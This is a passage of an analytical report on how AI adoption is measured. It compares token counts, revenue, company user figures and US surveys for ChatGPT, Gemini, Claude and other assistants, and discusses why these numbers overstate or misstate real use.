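The agent task uses about 1,600 times as many tokens as the question, though each counts as one message. About 94% of the agent's tokens come from rereading. If the agent read everything only once, the task would take 48,800 tokens.

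A few agent tasks are therefore enough to raise a token count sharply. An assistant that receives 1,000 of these chat questions processes 500,000 tokens. If one of the 1,000 is an agent task instead, the total rises to about 1.3 million, 2.6 times as many, with the same number of users and messages.

Google's internal developer tools, for example, processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day by May, according to Pichai. Google's workforce did not grow sixfold in those two months. Even if 100,000 employees used the tools, 3 trillion tokens a day would be 30 million each, or more than 20 million words, which is more than anyone could read. At that rate, the tools would process 90 trillion tokens in 30 days, nine times what all of Google's products processed in a month two years earlier.

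### Do token totals measure use?

Pichai called tokens "another great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, has called token usage a key indicator of the AI industry's ability to create value, CnTechPost reports. The Decoder disagreed, calling Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens "mostly window dressing". It argued that the total mainly reflects how much computing Google does, so a company could report rapid growth just by switching its users to a model that reasons for longer.

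The arithmetic of reasoning and agents supports The Decoder's point, but Google's figures for the following year suggest that heavier requests explain only part of the growth. Daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026, about as much as Google's token total across all surfaces, while the app's monthly users slightly more than doubled. The comparison is imperfect because the token total also covers Search and the API, where requests may have grown more slowly and become heavier. Google also doesn't explain whether a "request" is always something a person sends.

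A common reply to criticism like The Decoder's is that customers pay for API tokens, so those tokens at least represent demand. Google's revenue supports this. Pichai reported that revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models grew nearly 800%, or about ninefold, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In July, Google said it was still short of capacity, so traffic would have been higher if it could have served everyone.

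But revenue grew much more slowly than tokens in the period where the two can be compared. Revenue from these products was up nearly 400%, or about fivefold, in the last quarter of 2025, while API tokens rose about 52-fold on Tunguz's figures. Falling prices can explain part of the gap. Google cut the cost of serving a unit of Gemini by 78% during 2025, and if prices fell as far, five times the spending would buy about 23 times the tokens, which is less than half the actual rise. The comparison is rough because the revenue figure covers more than the API, but growth in paid tokens seems to overstate the growth in what customers were willing to spend.

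Customers also choose the task but not how many tokens it takes. Pichai said in May 2026 that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets". He was promoting a cheaper model, but his statement is consistent with agents using more tokens than buyers planned for. The companies could have stopped paying, so the demand is real, but it is demand for completed tasks. A customer who pays for 800,000 tokens to fix one bug would rather have bought the same fix for 50,000.

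Even genuine demand can come from very few buyers. Pichai said top companies were each processing about 1 trillion tokens a day, counting models from all suppliers. That is roughly 0.7 billion a minute, so 27 such companies would use as many tokens as Google's entire API handled in May 2026.

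## What do the figures say about the speed of adoption?

ChatGPT reached a billion users far sooner after launch than Facebook did, but only a little sooner than TikTok. Meta AI got there even faster because Meta put it into apps that billions of people already used. US surveys also show AI use growing, though their results differ on when it grew and how often people use it.

### The race to a billion users

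In July 2025, Epoch AI judged that people were adopting language models faster than almost any earlier technology. One way to test this is to compare how long different products took to reach a billion users. The times below come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

| Product | Months from launch to 1 billion users | Users counted |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 20 | Monthly |
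| Gemini | about 41 | Monthly |
| ChatGPT | about 44 | Weekly |
| TikTok | 49 | Monthly |
| Instagram | 92 | Monthly |
| Facebook | 103 | Monthly |

Press reports give different dates for when ChatGPT passed a billion users. OpenAI announced a billion "active users" on 31 July 2026, while the reports collected by The News in Data give dates from 6 August to the middle of that month. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so it took 44 months or slightly more by any of these dates. For Gemini, 41 months would mean it reached a billion in August 2026, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported the billion with its results in late October, after 43 months.

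Converting ChatGPT's weekly user count to a monthly one makes a bigger difference. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026. Based on OpenAI's figures for February and July, the weekly count in May was probably about 955 million, so the monthly count was roughly 15% higher. If the ratio was the same earlier, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users around January 2026, when its weekly count reached about 870 million. That was 37 or 38 months after launch, while Facebook took nearly three times as long. The estimate could be off by several months because it combines an outside firm's figure with OpenAI's own.

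The comparison still puts Facebook at a disadvantage, because it was open only to Harvard students at first and grew when far fewer people were online. TikTok grew in conditions more like ChatGPT's, and for about two and a half years it had more users than ChatGPT did at the same age. Some of those users came from another app, Musical.ly, which TikTok absorbed in 2018. ChatGPT therefore grew quickly partly because people already had phones and internet connections.

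In a late 2025 Epoch AI poll, about 34% of Americans over 65 said they had used an AI service in the past week. A similar share of that age group was online around 2007 and owned a smartphone around 2015 or 2016. ChatGPT was three years old at the time of the poll, so assistants reached older people faster than the internet or smartphones did. But trying a free website takes much less commitment than buying a phone. The poll may also have overstated use, since *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never used chatbots.

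### Is ChatGPT replacing Google Search?

Google's 5 trillion searches a year come to about 14 billion a day. ChatGPT's 2.57 billion daily messages in July 2025 were about 19% of that, but comparing conversations with searches is fairer than comparing messages with searches. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled 175,061 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The conversations averaged about 4.6 messages, including the assistant's replies, so the user presumably sent about 2.3.

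If ChatGPT conversations were the same length, 2.57 billion messages a day would make about 1.1 billion conversations, or 8% of the number of Google searches. If people need two searches on average to find something, the conversations would equal about 16% of the things people look up on Google.

Many conversations are also for things a search engine doesn't do, such as rewriting an email or talking through a bad day. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through a site for paid online tasks. In every country, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Growth in this kind of use adds to ChatGPT's messages without reducing Google searches.

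Google's reports are evidence against the idea that chatbots are simply replacing Search. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that AI Mode was increasing total Search queries and that Search usage had reached a record during the football World Cup. He did not give the number of queries, and a record during a World Cup is weak evidence about ordinary weeks. Search could also be losing some kinds of question to ChatGPT while gaining others. If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a query, some of the growth may come from Search becoming more like a chatbot.

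### Gemini and the other rivals

The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, 950 million in July 2026 and more than a billion in October 2026, according to Rijo. The number of users grew by 54% over the year. At that rate it would double about every 19 months, almost the same as ChatGPT's doubling time of 20 months. Growth slowed between July and October 2026, when the app added only about 50 million users.

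People also seem to use Gemini more often. Pichai said daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while monthly users slightly more than doubled in the year to May. The typical user must now open the app on more days each month. Daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May, so each daily user probably makes about twice as many requests as before.

The latest figures for the main assistants are below. Those for Meta AI, Claude and Grok (made by Elon Musk's xAI) come from The News in Data.

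| Assistant | Users | Date | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion monthly | October 2026 | Alphabet |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | about 245 million monthly | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| Grok | 117 million monthly | March 2026 | SpaceX |

Claude appears to be growing fastest, from a small base. Similarweb estimates that its phone app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later, doubling about every 3 months. Epoch AI also found that the share of US adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% to 4.3% over three surveys in March and April 2026, though the margins of error were wide.

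ChatGPT's lead in the US has narrowed. Rijo reports that Comscore put ChatGPT's share of prompts sent to seven assistants at 70% in January 2026 and 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT still received more prompts in June than in January if the total for the seven assistants grew by more than 40%.

### Why the users cannot be added up

The counts in the table add up to nearly 3.6 billion, but the number of people is much smaller because many use more than one assistant. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,505 US adults in May 2026. In the previous week, 24% had used one chatbot, 22% had used two and 19% had used three or more. The shares for each chatbot add up to 139% of adults, although only 65% had used any. The average user had therefore used about 2.1 chatbots and would be counted about twice in a sum of the companies' figures.

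AI built into other products makes the counts even harder to interpret. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI, and 21% said they had used Gemini in the past week. Of these users, 39% said they had typed a question into the Gemini app or website, and 47% said they had seen an AI summary above Google's search results (they could give more than one answer). About 8% of adults had therefore used Gemini as a separate assistant, compared with 31% who had used ChatGPT. Among Meta AI's users, 21% had gone to its own app or website.

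Google's figure of one billion users covers the Gemini app, so it should leave out people who only saw a search summary. But the app comes with Android phones, and an outside estimate is lower. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, about a quarter fewer than the 900 million Google announced that month.

### What do independent checks show?

Outside data broadly support OpenAI's account of very fast growth until autumn 2025 and slower growth afterwards. Epoch AI found that people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, more than any other app. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person can install an app on two devices or reinstall it. Visits to ChatGPT's website were flat from September, and its monthly users grew 5% between August and November, while Gemini's grew 30%.

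People also spent more time in the apps. ChatGPT users averaged 17 minutes a day in November 2025, up 6% from March, and Gemini users averaged 11 minutes, up 120% over the same period. Time spent is an imperfect measure of how heavily people use an assistant, because a better assistant may finish the same job sooner.

Surveys have the advantage of counting each person once, however many accounts they have. The frequency figures in the next table come from Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* and Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The other new source is Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026).

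| Survey of US adults | Date | Use AI at all or weekly | Use it daily or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 49% (at all) | 24% |
| Edison Research | February 2026 | 52% (weekly) | |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | March 2026 | 50% (past week) | 8% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | 65% (past week) | |
| Edison Research | May 2026 | 65% (weekly) | |
| Ipsos for Epoch AI | August 2026 | | 19% |

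The surveys give similar estimates of how many people use AI, but are less consistent on timing. Three of them put use at about half of adults in early 2026, and two put it at 65% in May. Edison Research found 52% in February 2026, but Rainie and Anderson had already found 52% in early 2025. If both are right, weekly use did not change for a year and then rose by 13 percentage points in three months.

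Polls for Epoch AI provide some evidence that adoption stalled in 2025. The share of registered voters who used AI at least once or twice a week was 36.5% in early summer and 38.9% in November. The sudden jump is harder to believe because it would mean 36 million new weekly users in the US alone, when ChatGPT was adding only about 20 million a month worldwide. Many of the new users would have to have come to AI through other products.

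Some evidence suggests slower adoption. In Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America*, just under six in ten people who knew about AI tools used them often or sometimes, almost the same as in November 2025. But because that share only covers people familiar with the tools, it can stay flat while the number of frequent users rises as more people hear about AI.

Question wording has a large effect on how frequent AI use appears to be. Pew's 24% and Ipsos' 8% come from surveys about two weeks apart, but Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, whereas Ipsos asked on how many days they had used AI in the last week and counted those who said six or seven. People may overstate their usual use, or may have used AI less than usual that week. Changes within one series are therefore more reliable than differences between surveys, and the rise from 8% to 19% is the best evidence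 that AI use is becoming a daily habit in the US. That series will be hard to extend because the highest answer changed to "5 or more days" in the October 2026 wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

### Who are the newer users?

ChatGPT's growth has moved towards older people and away from its earliest markets. OpenAI reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages on consumer plans in the first quarter of 2026, but the share sent by people over 35 grew. In messages per person, the Dominican Republic rose from 53rd to 44th place among countries, Haiti from 91st to 82nd, Mexico from 60th to 54th and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. Of the ten countries that rose fastest, only Austria, at 11th, was in the top 30.

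India affects the worldwide total more than the US does. According to Epoch AI, daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold in the year to late 2025, and India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the US. Use grew more slowly in the US, where Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 34% a year earlier. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide more than doubled over about the same period. The true US increase may be somewhat larger, because Pew's earlier survey asked a broader question, whether people had "ever used" ChatGPT.

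Chatbot use could still grow among older Americans. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports daily use by 34% of people aged 30 to 49, 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those over 65. About seven in ten people who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, while 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. If only that 21% started and nobody stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

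### Does use deepen as people stay?

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To get mostly new users, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They then compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

Over the six months, the average number of messages Copilot users sent per conversation and the length of their sentences each grew by a factor of about 1.5. But individual users' sentences became only 6–10% longer, and people active on 11 to 25 days sent slightly fewer messages per conversation as time went on. Most of the overall change came from new users, who from the start behaved differently from earlier ones. The heaviest users also stood out from their first conversations, so they had not gradually learned to use Copilot that way.

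This and OpenAI's finding that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up can both be true, because the two studies measure different things. If someone goes from using an assistant once a week to using it every day, and has the same kind of conversation each time, OpenAI would record a sevenfold increase because it counts messages over 28 days, while Hicke and Tomlinson would record no change because they compare active days with one another. People may well come back more often without doing anything new, and Copilot's users tried 10–30% fewer kinds of task as time went on.

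The researchers also examined WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Individual habits changed little there too, but its users were unusually expert and the study could identify them only by IP address. Both datasets mostly predate reasoning models and agents, which may have changed habits more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, however, studied a longer period and found that individual users came to express themselves more in their conversations.

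### Which figures should forecasters use?

The best measure of how widely assistants have been adopted is the share of people who used one in the past week, taken from a repeated survey that asks representative samples the same question each time. No survey in the table covers the whole world, so forecasters need company counts for a global estimate. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are a better starting point than the sum of all assistants' users, though that figure leaves out people who use only its rivals.

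Token counts are more useful for forecasting demand for computing, since a small group of users can account for much of the work. In March 2026, only 9% of US weekly AI users told Ipsos that they had ever used an AI system that completed tasks on its own, so token use could rise substantially without any new users. Efficiency gains can offset some of that growth. If tokens grew sevenfold while the computing needed for each fell by 60%, demand for computing would grow only 2.8 times. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI Mode's responses cost less than at any time since its launch, even with more advanced features.

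None of these figures measures productivity, which is output per hour of work. Someone who needs ten messages to finish a report adds ten times as much to the message count as a colleague who needs one, but has probably got less done. In surveys, 30% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. Among employed AI users, 20% told Ipsos that AI now does parts of their job they used to do themselves. These answers are people's beliefs about their work. To measure productivity, researchers would have to compare people's output per hour with and without an assistant.
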